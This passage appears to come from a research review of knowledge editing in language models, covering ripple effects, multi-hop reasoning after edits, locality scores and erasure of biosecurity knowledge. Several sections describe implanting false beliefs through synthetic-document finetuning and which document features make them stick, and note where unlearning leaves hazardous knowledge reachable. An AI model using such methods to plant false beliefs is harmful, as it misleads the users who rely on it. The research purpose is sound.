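Editing methods have improved considerably since RippleEdits appeared, but mostly at storing facts. *SUIT* (2025) tested AlphaEdit on 100 edits to popular subjects. AlphaEdit scored 100% on subject aliasing and preservation, 48% on Compositionality I and 21% on logical generalization. SUIT's method scored 50% on Compositionality I and 26% on logical generalization, and both methods scored zero on Compositionality II.

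Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both wanted and unwanted spread on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. The table gives the share of related facts that changed as they should, and the share of facts that should have stayed the same but that the edit turned from right to wrong. PMET is a close relative of MEMIT, and GLAME uses a knowledge graph to help an edit spread.

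| Method | Entailed changes that appeared | Facts the edit spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| PMET | 59% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |
| GLAME | 68% | 54% |

These facts are all close neighbours of the edit, so the last column doesn't mean that an edit ruins two-thirds of a model's knowledge. AlphaEdit spoiled the most neighbours here even though it protects the keys of 100,000 sampled facts, so protecting a broad sample evidently doesn't protect the facts closest to the edit.

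Huang, Liu and colleagues found that an edit's wanted and unwanted effects on other facts depend on different things. Edits spoiled more of the facts that should be preserved when those facts lay close together in the model. Facts that should change scored best when their keys were moderately close to the edited key. When the keys were very close, scores could fall because one weight change had to produce different answers from nearly the same input. Their method works out the new answers for the whole neighbourhood of facts together and rejects an edit that looks unachievable. It improved RippleEdits scores by at least 7%.

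Other researchers deliberately add the consequences of an edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out what else should change, and calls logical generalization the most challenging criterion. PropMEND trains a second network to produce weight changes that spread to related questions. Both need rules or examples that specify what should follow, so researchers still have to answer the question about Rome.

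### Editing with "not"

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even successful fact edits are mostly shortcuts. The researchers tested nine recent methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models then answered "English" to both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". When the researchers used the negated sentence for the edit instead, the models again answered "English" to both. All nine methods failed on negated questions in all four datasets, and all did markedly worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

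This failure is unsurprising because these methods edit at the last token of the subject's name, and the model reads from left to right. At "Darrieux", the model has not yet read "is" or "is not", so both sentences produce the same key and receive the same new value. Only the later layers can account for the "not", and nothing in the edit trains them to do so. Some of the failure may also come from a general weakness at completing negated sentences.

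More generally, Ye and colleagues point out that an edit specifies the answer to one question, and infinitely many models give that answer but differ on everything else. Technical details can affect which of these models an editing method produces. For example, lowering MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 did more to reduce the edited model's tendency to repeat the new answer than a method designed for that purpose.

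### Teaching a model a whole false world

A different approach is to teach the model the consequences along with the fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that assume a false claim is true. Each set of documents starts from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. The description can settle questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether the length of a year would change if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

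The team implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested them indirectly. A model that believes people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and consider it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on documents usually did so, as did models given a carefully written prompt. AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests, even though the team had broken each description into many separate edits.

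The prompted model often abandoned the claim when the researchers told it to answer from common sense or had another model argue against the claim. The model trained on documents usually kept the claim, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a similar limit to in-context editing with Qwen3-8B. The unmodified model often went along with a false fact in its prompt, but it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. A readout of its activations also showed words such as "false" and "wrong" more strongly than usual. On simple questions, it used the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. Training the model on documents about 10,000 other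 facts, with each fact placed in the prompt before its documents, raised this rate to 86% for new facts. However, the resulting model was still easier to talk out of a new fact than a model trained on that fact directly.

In-context editing's lead on RippleEdits therefore shows that models can reason from a premise, which is different from accepting it. That is enough for many purposes, since someone who wants a model to work out what would follow from a new definition of "publisher" may not care whether the model accepts the definition.

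### From facts to concepts

RippleEdits tests relations between particular things, such as people, places and organizations, using rules that give definite answers. Concepts rarely have such rules. If one person is another's sibling, the reverse is true by definition, but no definition settles whether a cobra that becomes a dog keeps its venom. A concept test therefore needs to accept several answers or compare probabilities, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues do in their artificial world. That world includes one dependency suited to such a test, in which a thing's category affects its likely country, but the published results don't show how edits to it performed.

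The explanations probably carry over from fact edits to definition edits better than the scores do. Gradient similarity and key overlap don't depend on whether an edit concerns a fact or a definition, so either could help explain the low Instance Change scores on ConceptEdit. Researchers could check this by measuring GradSim between a definition and each of its instances before the edit, but no one seems to have published such an experiment.

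Slocum and colleagues' results are the closest to concept editing, because several of the claims they tested concern a general law or a whole kind of thing, such as cakes or Roman concrete. The results suggest that a broad change can alter distantly related beliefs if the training material describes in enough detail a world where the claim is true. But this takes tens of thousands of documents for each claim, whereas concept editing was attractive because the edits were small and needed little computation.

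## Whether edits hold in multi-step reasoning

Many questions take more than one fact to answer. To name the spouse of the British prime minister, a model has to know who the prime minister is and whom that person married. An edit that changes the prime minister should therefore change the answer, even though the edited fact is not itself the answer. Researchers call these multi-hop questions, where each hop is one fact, and use them as the main test of portability. The edits in the standard tests change facts about particular people, places and organizations, not definitions, categories or values, so the results are only indirect evidence about concept edits.

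### Chains of facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE* from chains of two to four Wikidata facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. They then changed one to four facts in each chain and had ChatGPT write three versions of a question about the whole chain. A model passes if it answers any of the three correctly, so the scores are somewhat generous. The dataset has 9,218 cases with false edits and 1,868 with real changes between 2021 and 2023. The table gives GPT-J's results on a sample of 3,000 false-edit cases, with the model edited separately for each case.

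| Method | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 47% | 27% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73% | 60% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88% | 85% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96% | 91% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Editing removed most of GPT-J's already limited ability to combine facts. The unedited model could recall every fact in every chain, yet it answered only 40% of the multi-hop questions correctly. After a ROME edit, it could still recall all the facts it needed in 85% of cases, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell to 7%.

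The gap between edit success and multi-hop accuracy was wider for real-world changes. ROME inserted all of them, but the model correctly answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions, or 11% with a chain of thought. MEND did better here, at 16% without a chain of thought and 38% with one, perhaps because it suits relations such as "head of state".

Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the edits in a searchable list. The model splits the question into parts and drafts an answer to each. A retriever then finds the closest edit, and the model revises its draft if the two conflict. MeLLo raised GPT-J's score to 39%. On GPT-3.5 it reached 52%, but this fell to 31% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 cases at once. Later methods train the model for this task. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu,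 Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoT2Edit, which teaches a model to reason from edits that a retriever places in its prompt.

### Following one question through an edited model

One MQuAKE question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. For this question, two false edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing.

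| Step | Before the edits | After the edits | Did an edit change this fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created WALL-E? | Andrew Stanton | James Watt | Yes |
| Who employed that person? | Pixar | University of Glasgow | No |
| Where are the employer's headquarters? | Emeryville | Beijing | Yes |

If the model still retrieves Stanton at the first step, it follows the rest of the old chain and answers "Emeryville". If it retrieves Watt, it must then recall Watt's employer, a fact the original question did not require. If it reaches the university, it may still give the location as Glasgow.

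The way ROME stores facts may explain why the Beijing edit is especially fragile. ROME writes the new location into one layer, under the key that the name "University of Glasgow" produces when the model reads it. The question doesn't contain that name, so a model that answers immediately has to work out the employer internally. By then, the computation may already have passed the edited layer. A chain of thought should help, because once the model has written "University of Glasgow", it reads the name from the first layer onwards. This may be why ROME's score rose from 7% to 20%.

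The WALL-E edit has a different problem. The question does name the film, so the edit takes effect. But ROME chose the new value to make the model write "James Watt", and later layers may not be able to use that value to look up facts about Watt. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests the two situations separately on GPT-J, with 240 two-hop questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second.

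A new definition will often resemble the Beijing edit, because the question may not contain the redefined word. Suppose "publisher" now means a very tall building, and somebody asks whether Victoria University Press has lifts. The model must first recall that the press is a publisher, then apply the new definition. ConceptEdit's yes-or-no questions avoid this by naming the category. Reclassifying a cobra as a dog is more like the WALL-E edit, because questions about cobras normally name them.

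### What the second step uses

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that a two-hop question uses. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention components and MLPs, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. To find the important edges, they compare two prompts that differ only in their subject, such as one that asks who leads the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen and the same one about Lionel Messi. They move the input from one prompt to the other in $m$ small steps and give each edge $e$ the score

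$$\phi(e) = (x_e^{\text{Santos}} - x_e^{\text{Messi}})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_e}$$

where $x_e$ is the signal that the edge carries and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the answer. An edge gets a high score if its signal differs between the prompts and the answer is sensitive to that signal. The few thousand edges with the highest scores make up the circuit.

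Across 100 two-hop questions, the important components in the first eleven layers were mostly MLPs, which fits earlier findings about how models recall single facts. Another group of MLPs mattered in layers 17 to 22, and both MLPs and attention mattered in layers 29 to 35. The team also compared a two-hop question about the video game Crysis 2, which leads to its developer Crytek and then to English, with the single fact linking Crytek to English. Most of the components that the model used only for the two-hop question were in the middle and late layers, so an editing method based only on single-fact recall would miss them.

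Their editing method, MCircKE, trains low-rank adapters on the circuit and freezes everything else. The table compares its results on 1,000 MQuAKE cases with those from training other parts of the model.

| Parts trained | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61% | 39% |
| MLPs only | 59% | 26% |
| Random edges, as many as in the circuit | 26% | 15% |
| The circuit | 73% | 68% |

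Training only the MLPs stored the facts almost as well as training the whole model, but the edited model was much worse at using them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an edit has to change how information moves through the model as well as where the model stores it. But training the whole model, which also changes attention, still reached only 39%, so including attention isn't sufficient.

MCircKE finds the circuit with prompts that chain together the original facts of the case, which gives it information about the coming question that an ordinary editor would lack. Its lead over the strongest rival, CaKE, shrank as models grew, from about 15 points on GPT-2 Large to 8 on GPT-2 XL and 3 on GPT-J. CaKE trains the model on invented multi-hop questions that use the new fact, without looking for a circuit.

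*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account at the level of single neurons, using GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. In this account, the intermediate answer activates "query neurons", which activate "value neurons" in later layers, and these push the model towards the final answer. A query neuron's score is its output vector multiplied by the key of a later neuron, which measures how strongly the first activates the second. Switching off 100 query neurons in one layer of GPT-J reduced performance on two-hop questions by 46%, and doing so in another layer reduced it by 62%. The number of active value neurons in the following layers dropped from 77 to 17.

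ACE edits the layers that contain either kind of neuron. It averaged 46% on multi-hop questions with GPT-J and 58% with Qwen3-8B. The paper's abstract reports gains of 9 and 37 points over PMET, but MEMIT did better than PMET on GPT-J, averaging 39%, and ROME did better on Qwen3-8B, averaging 29%. On GPT-J questions that involved a single edit, MEMIT scored 64% and ACE 45%. The paper also places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, but the model's layers are numbered 0 to 27, so the exact locations are doubtful.

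Hase and colleagues' work on causal tracing found that the components that carry information aren't always the best ones to edit, which is a reason to be careful with both accounts. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by showing that their circuit works far better than a random one of the same size. The evidence for ACE is weaker. Skipping its most important layers lowered its accuracy, but this also reduced the total amount of editing, and skipping less important layers might have caused some of the same drop.

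### Comparing, sorting and counting

*Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents the ReCoE benchmark, which covers six ways to use facts other than following a chain.

| Kind of reasoning | Example |
|---|---|
| Superlative | What is the largest city in British Columbia? |
| Comparative | Has the Chicago or the Pittsburgh ice hockey team won more Stanley Cups? |
| Sorting | Put Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle in order of size. |
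| Counting | How many symphonies did Beethoven compose? |
| Aggregation | How many states and provinces do the United States, Canada and Mexico have in total? |
| Subtraction | How many more provinces does Mexico have than Canada? |

The question doesn't state which facts are needed to answer it, whereas a MQuAKE question spells out the chain. The researchers create each edit by swapping facts between two subjects or changing a number, so that the right answer changes. They then count how often the model's answer changes from the original to the new one. They tested Tülu, a family of chat models built on Llama, with chain-of-thought reasoning.

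| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts in the prompt | 31% | 45% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| MEMIT | 3% | 6% | not tested |

Larger models reasoned better from facts in the prompt but no better from facts in their weights. To find out why, Hua and colleagues split a correct answer into two parts:

$$P(\text{new answer} \mid Q) = P(\text{new facts} \mid Q)\;P(\text{new answer} \mid Q,\ \text{new facts})$$

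To answer the question $Q$, the model must recall the new facts and draw the right conclusion from them. Fine-tuned models had learned the edited statements but mostly failed to recall them. The 7-billion-parameter model's final answers still followed from its stated reasons 81% of the time, compared with 87% before editing, but those reasons rarely included the new facts. After MEMIT edits, only 15% of the reasoning was coherent, so the edits had damaged the model's basic ability to reason. Many ReCoE facts don't fit neatly into a subject, a relation and an object, which puts MEMIT at a disadvantage.

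The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's average combines a score of 51% on comparisons with scores below 9% on each of the other five kinds of question. The comparison score is misleading, because when there are only two candidates, as with the two hockey teams, a model that has started choosing at random will give the new answer about half the time.

### Practising with the new fact

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can't use edited facts because editing never requires them to. It proposes training a model on problems it can solve only with the new fact. The main tests use Qwen3-32B, which is designed to write long chains of thought, so they are more relevant to current systems than tests on GPT-J.

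Suppose the edit makes a fictional Robert Sterling the head of McDonald's. The method has three steps.

1. Gemini 3 writes a background story that explains the change and connects it with things the model already knows.
2. The unedited model lists related facts, such as the McDonald's slogan, and combines them with the new one into questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that the model could answer without the new fact.
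3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt. The model being edited, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

The third step is called context distillation. With $c$ for the story, $q$ for the question and $r$ for the response, it minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(r \mid c, q)\ \big\|\ p_{\text{student}}(r \mid q)\bigr)$$

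This quantity is zero when the student gives every response the same probability as the teacher does, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Training changes only a low-rank adapter. The story appears in about one in ten of the student's training examples and never in the test. The teacher's responses can contain either the final answer alone or both the reasoning and the answer.

Most editing benchmarks contain bizarre changes, so Gao and colleagues also made FictBio, a test set of realistic ones, such as new company heads and government officials. The new people have invented names so that the model has no earlier associations with them. The table shows Qwen3-32B's portability on FictBio and on MQuAKE's false edits. "Direct questions" means the same distillation with questions that simply ask for the new fact. "ICE" here means an earlier distillation method, not in-context editing.

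| Method | Realistic, answering at once | Realistic, reasoning first | False, answering at once | False, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 3.6% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| ICE | 68.7% | 50.5% | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Distillation, direct questions, answers only | 88.7% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Distillation, direct questions, with reasoning | | 44.4% | | 60.8% |
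| Distillation, multi-hop questions, answers only | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Distillation, multi-hop questions, with reasoning | | 89.8% | | 83.0% |

AlphaEdit's 4.3% is striking because the model gave the new answer to 96.5% of the direct questions about the same updates. The realistic updates support the paper's explanation less well than the false ones do. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 86.5% without practice in combining facts, and adding multi-hop practice to distillation with direct questions gained only about 5 points, or 2 when the model reasoned first. Most of the new method's advantage over AlphaEdit therefore comes from training the model instead of calculating a weight change.

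Practice appeared to matter more for questions that needed two or three new facts. When the model reasoned first, practice raised accuracy on these questions from 84% to 99%. However, the published percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 such questions, each run three times. Some of the questions may also be easy to guess, since ROME scored 14% on this set and 3% on the supposedly easier questions.

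The evidence for practice is much stronger on false edits, where it raised portability from 36% to 89% when the model answered immediately. Practice also helped on ReCoE, where the full method scored 79%, compared with 66% for distillation with direct questions and 42% for AlphaEdit. Gao and colleagues reworded the multi-hop questions in FictBio and MQuAKE and got similar scores, so the model hadn't just memorized the wording. This doesn't rule out that a practice question happened to combine the same two facts as a test question.

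The story itself helps the edit. When the team replaced it with a bare statement of the new fact, edit success and portability fell for every distillation method, possibly because of how the teacher reasoned. Given only the bare statement, the teacher sometimes wrote that "the user wants me to use their provided fact" despite its conflict with reality. A student that copies such reasoning learns to treat the fact as a temporary instruction.

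The method caused no measurable loss on MMLU, and it still beat the alternatives when it had half as many practice questions. After five rounds of edits, accuracy on the earlier edits had fallen only modestly. The edited models occasionally used a new fact where it didn't apply.

### When reasoning overrules the edit

A chain of thought gives the old fact more chances to come up, though it should also make an edit easier to use by letting the model write down the intermediate answer. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, AlphaEdit's success on the direct questions about the realistic updates fell from 96.5% to 17.5%, and ROME's fell from 90% to 5%. These questions required only the edited fact, so most of the edits failed even though the model didn't have to combine that fact with a second one.

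After an AlphaEdit edit, the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts rose from 86% to 92% when it reasoned, so it hadn't broken down as Tülu did after MEMIT edits. It was probably reasoning competently from what it knew before the edit. Anyone who measures edit success on a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off will therefore overestimate how well the edit works in normal use.

Gao and colleagues' method had a similar weakness on false edits. With training on answers alone, portability fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when the model reasoned first. In one case the model recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, called it "fictional" and reverted to its pre-edit information. For Llama 3.1-70B, which isn't designed for long reasoning, portability fell only from 84.8% to 78.3%. This supports the view that extended reasoning exposes the conflict between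 an edit and the model's earlier information, although the two models differ in other ways.

Training the student on the teacher's reasoning mostly solved the problem for false edits, bringing portability back to 83%. But on realistic updates, it reduced accuracy on questions that needed several new facts from 99% to 58%, because the student repeated steps from the teacher's reasoning that were irrelevant to the new question. An editor would therefore need to judge how implausible a change is to the model before choosing a training method. Many of the concept edits tested so far, such as giving "publisher" the definition of a tall building, would presumably count as implausible.

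*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of conflict in models that read images. In one example, the image shows the central library of Mexico's national university, and the edit is meant to make the model identify it as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit looks almost perfect under standard scoring, which feeds the model the desired answer one token at a time, so the model never reasons. When Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, responded freely, it recognized the library and rejected the edit.

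The stricter measure requires both a correct answer and reasoning that relies on the edit. The table gives the scores for in-context editing when the model sees a different photograph of the same thing.

| Model | Image compatible with the edit | Image contradicts the edit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% | 6.1% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% | 10.8% |

Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the ability to reason against an edit, because LLaVA-1.5 writes no reasoning and nearly always complies. But they also describe Qwen2.5-VL as having no built-in reasoning, and it complied even less often than Vision-R1, so written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Newer models may give the image more weight than the prompt, which is reasonable when the prompt is wrong.

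Editing the weights caused a different problem. Vision-R1 uses a fixed format to separate its reasoning from its answer, and after fine-tuning it never produced that format correctly. Some of its answers were still right, so the edit had changed the fact but disrupted how the model normally works.

The team's own method, also called CRANE, retrieves the edit and trains the model to rely on it over the image. This raised success on contradictory images to 97%. In multi-hop questions about such images, the model used the new identity as an intermediate step 97% of the time but reached the right final answer only 41% of the time.

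### Right answers by the wrong route

A correct final answer may also overstate how well a model uses an edit. Wu, Ding and colleagues (*Reason-KE++*, 2025) put the edits in the prompt and trained Qwen2.5-7B to break each MQuAKE question into steps. The table shows the results as they rewarded more parts of the response.

| Training | Right final answer | Right number of steps | Right intermediate answers |
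|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 82% | 21% | 14% |
| Plus a reward for the final answer | 95% | 19% | 16% |
| Plus rewards for the format and the steps | 95% | 95% | 87% |

Rewarding the final answer improved the answers but not the steps, which were almost as bad before the reward as after it. Wu and colleagues overstate this effect when they call the reward a trap that makes the reasoning collapse. Rewarding the steps then corrected them but didn't change the proportion of right answers, so comparing final answers alone couldn't have distinguished the two models. However, a wrong number of steps isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, because a model can sensibly merge two steps into one.

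Models can take shortcuts on MQuAKE. Wu and colleagues found that in 1,852 of the 3,000 test cases, one of the supporting facts states the final answer. In the WALL-E question, for example, if the prompt says that the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing, a model can answer "Beijing" because it's the only city mentioned, without knowing anything about James Watt. When they added irrelevant facts to these cases, the accuracy of an earlier method, EditCoT, fell from 64% to 25%, while Reason-KE++ stayed above 98%. The shortcut is mainly a concern when the edits are in the prompt, since a model with edited weights has no list of new facts to copy from.

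*PokeMQA* (2023) proposes a stricter score that counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain. The score can't be used for a model that answers without showing its steps.

A wrong answer can also mislead, because the error may be unrelated to the edit. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer is headquartered. An earlier version of their model accepted the edit but answered "Houston" instead of Washington. They count this as old knowledge overriding a new fact, but the model used the edit correctly and got the location of NASA's headquarters wrong, which no edit had changed. Multi-hop scoring counts this as a failed edit, which is one reason to compare edited models with the unedited one.

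### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

Multi-hop tests measure whether a model uses a new fact, but not whether it sticks to that fact when someone disputes it. Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on synthetic documents. These beliefs usually survived such challenges, while beliefs given in a prompt often didn't. The editing method AlphaEdit did poorly even without a challenge.

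Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see which features strengthen the model's belief. They started with poor documents that contradicted the description of the false world, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. The belief became considerably stronger when they had Claude remove the contradictions and state the claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less, and the apparent credibility of their sources had little effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, especially in tests that gave the model highly technical text.

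Stories and documents probably work better than bare statements mainly because they explain how the new fact fits with everything else, so the model meets fewer contradictions when it reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that models reject bare statements because real-world knowledge doesn't normally come in that form. But if resemblance to real text were the main cause, realism should have mattered more in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. Both methods are also limited when the new claim is implausible. Qwen3-32B dismissed an absurd marriage as fictional, and Llama 3.3 70B could still recognize a false claim that contradicted basic physics.

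The number of documents seems to matter too, although the evidence is less direct. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents to train a model on a single fact. They trained another model to believe facts in its prompt, using only 200 to 500 documents for each training fact and none for the test facts. This may be part of why it was easier to talk out of them.

Of these experiments, only those by Slocum and colleagues come close to testing a concept in multi-step reasoning, and even their claim about baking changes one property of cakes, not the definition of a cake. A new definition would have to hold in reasoning about every instance, including in questions that never mention the redefined word.

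## Damage to knowledge and safety training that the edit should have left alone

An edit can remain effective when the model reasons and still damage the model's other knowledge or its learned refusals. Researchers usually check for this with a locality score, a general test such as MMLU, or both. Several recent studies show that a model can score well on either one despite considerable damage.

### Damage by distance from the target

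Studies of erasure typically test a model on the erased subject and on general knowledge, but not on related topics, such as vaccines when the erased subject is virology. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to test these related topics.

They call the loss on a single concept $c'$ its knowledge-delta. If $U$ is a model's accuracy on questions about $c'$, $\theta$ the original model and $\theta'$ the edited one, then

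$$\Delta(c') = U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')$$

The semantic distance $d(c, c')$ measures how loosely $c'$ is related to the target $c$. The ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss over all concepts at that distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(c') \mid d(c,c') = x\bigr]$$

Plotting $R$ against $x$ gives a curve. To compute one point on it, suppose that three topics lie at the same distance from an influenza virus that was erased from the model. The accuracies in this example are invented.

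| Topic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Knowledge-delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhinovirus | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Enterovirus | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Human metapneumovirus | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

The curve's height at this distance is $(20 + 10 + 6)/3 = 12$ points.

The real benchmark starts from the biosecurity questions in WMDP. Claude Sonnet 4 named the topic of each question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, the team retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, giving 352,961 different questions in all. For "Influenza B virus", the close articles include other influenza viruses, those ranked between 100 and 250 cover subjects such as virus-like particles, and those ranked beyond 500 are mostly unrelated. Crowd workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when they compared a very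 close article with a distant one, but no more often than chance when both were distant.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight erasure methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The unedited model was about equally accurate on topics at every distance from the target. All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and with most of them accuracy recovered further away. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to write like a novice. Gradient Difference, which trains the model to do badly on one set of texts and well on another, caused large losses at every distance. So did TAR, which is designed to resist later retraining. Two other methods barely changed accuracy on distant topics. Earlier tests with MMLU had found only small losses for these methods.

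The curve also depends on when training stops. RMU, which scrambles the activations on dangerous text, kept lowering accuracy as training continued. With ELM, accuracy dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered.

The team repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and got nearly identical curves for the same method. They conclude that the curve depends on the method rather than the model. This is well supported for ELM, which they ran on all four models, and less so for RMU, which they ran on two. They tested the other six methods on only one model.

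The losses at long distances are probably overstated. The erasure targets biosecurity as a whole, but the benchmark measures distance from one topic at a time. An article ranked 600th for anthrax may rank fifth for another erased topic, so it counts at both distances. Each question appears about eight times on average, so some of the apparent long-range damage is close to a different target. Counting each article only at its shortest distance would correct this.

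### Too narrow and too broad at once

The erased models answered questions about closely neighbouring topics, and even differently worded questions about the same topics, much better than the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and argue that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of concepts.

They also suggest that a model may have unlearned only the exact items used in training. That is unlikely, because WMDP is designed to withhold its test questions from the erasure method. A more plausible explanation is that WMDP's questions resemble the specialist papers used for the erasure, while questions drawn from Wikipedia ask for encyclopaedic facts.

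Some of the gap may come from the benchmark itself. The article closest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name, and a good erasure should leave knowledge of the album intact. The right answer is C in 44% of the questions and D in only 8%, so a ruined model that always chose C would score 44% instead of the usual 25%. The team says this imbalance doesn't affect comparisons of a model before and after an edit, but it would if the edit made the model favour one letter.

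Even so, the results show how an erasure can be both too narrow and too broad. In an invented example, an erasure cuts accuracy on WMDP from 75% to 30%, on ordinary questions about the same pathogens from 80% to 65%, and on immunology from 80% to 72%. Somebody looking for information about a pathogen can still get most of it by asking in ordinary terms, while a student of immunology gets worse answers. Strengthening the erasure would reduce the first problem but probably worsen the second. Both arise because the method changes how the model processes text that resembles the method's training examples, which includes some harmless text and leaves out some dangerous text.

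### What locality scores miss

The standard locality tests for fact edits have a more basic problem. Locality is supposed to measure whether the model's answer to an unrelated question stayed the same after the edit, but the tests usually check whether it matches a fixed correct answer.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used set of factual questions. The model's answers agreed with the official ones only 33% of the time. When they agreed, the model used the exact official wording just 0.5% of the time. For example, it might write "MIT" instead of the full name.

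A more lenient scoring method gives the model the earlier tokens of the official answer and checks whether it predicts the next one. The unedited model scored 41% on questions it could answer and 38% on those it couldn't, so this score hardly measures knowledge. A model given "Massachusetts" may well continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

The team proposes comparing the two models directly. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ tokens that the original model considers most likely to follow a question, and $S_k^*$ the same for the edited model. The score is the share that they have in common:

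$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

If four of the five likeliest tokens are the same, for example, the overlap is 80%.

The old and new scores were tested by making 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT while varying the weight it gives to old knowledge. Lower weights allow the edits to disturb that knowledge more, so a good locality score should fall as the weight does. In the table, "old answer preferred" means the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the one inserted by the edit.

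| Weight on old knowledge | CounterFact: old answer preferred | CounterFact: same likeliest token | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: same likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89% | 100% | 39% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 90% | 95% | 39% | 83% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 88% | 77% | 43% | 44% |
| 150 | 87% | 74% | 43% | 29% |

The old scores barely changed, and on ZsRE the edited models scored higher than the unedited one, which makes no sense for a measure of preservation. The edits may have taught the models the dataset's style of answering.

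The new score is stricter than it needs to be. A model that begins its answer with "The" instead of a name hasn't necessarily forgotten anything, so an overlap of 29% doesn't mean that it lost 71% of its knowledge. But the new score does show differences between methods that don't show up in the old ones. AlphaEdit and MEMIT had nearly the same old score on CounterFact, at 87% and 88%. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit kept the same most likely token for 33% of questions and MEMIT for 46%.

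Liu, Xu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on both datasets. Under the old scores, the rankings on the two datasets were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.82 under the new scores. These averages exaggerate the contrast, because one of the two old correlations is between different measures. The old measure used on both datasets had a correlation of 0.28, which is still low.

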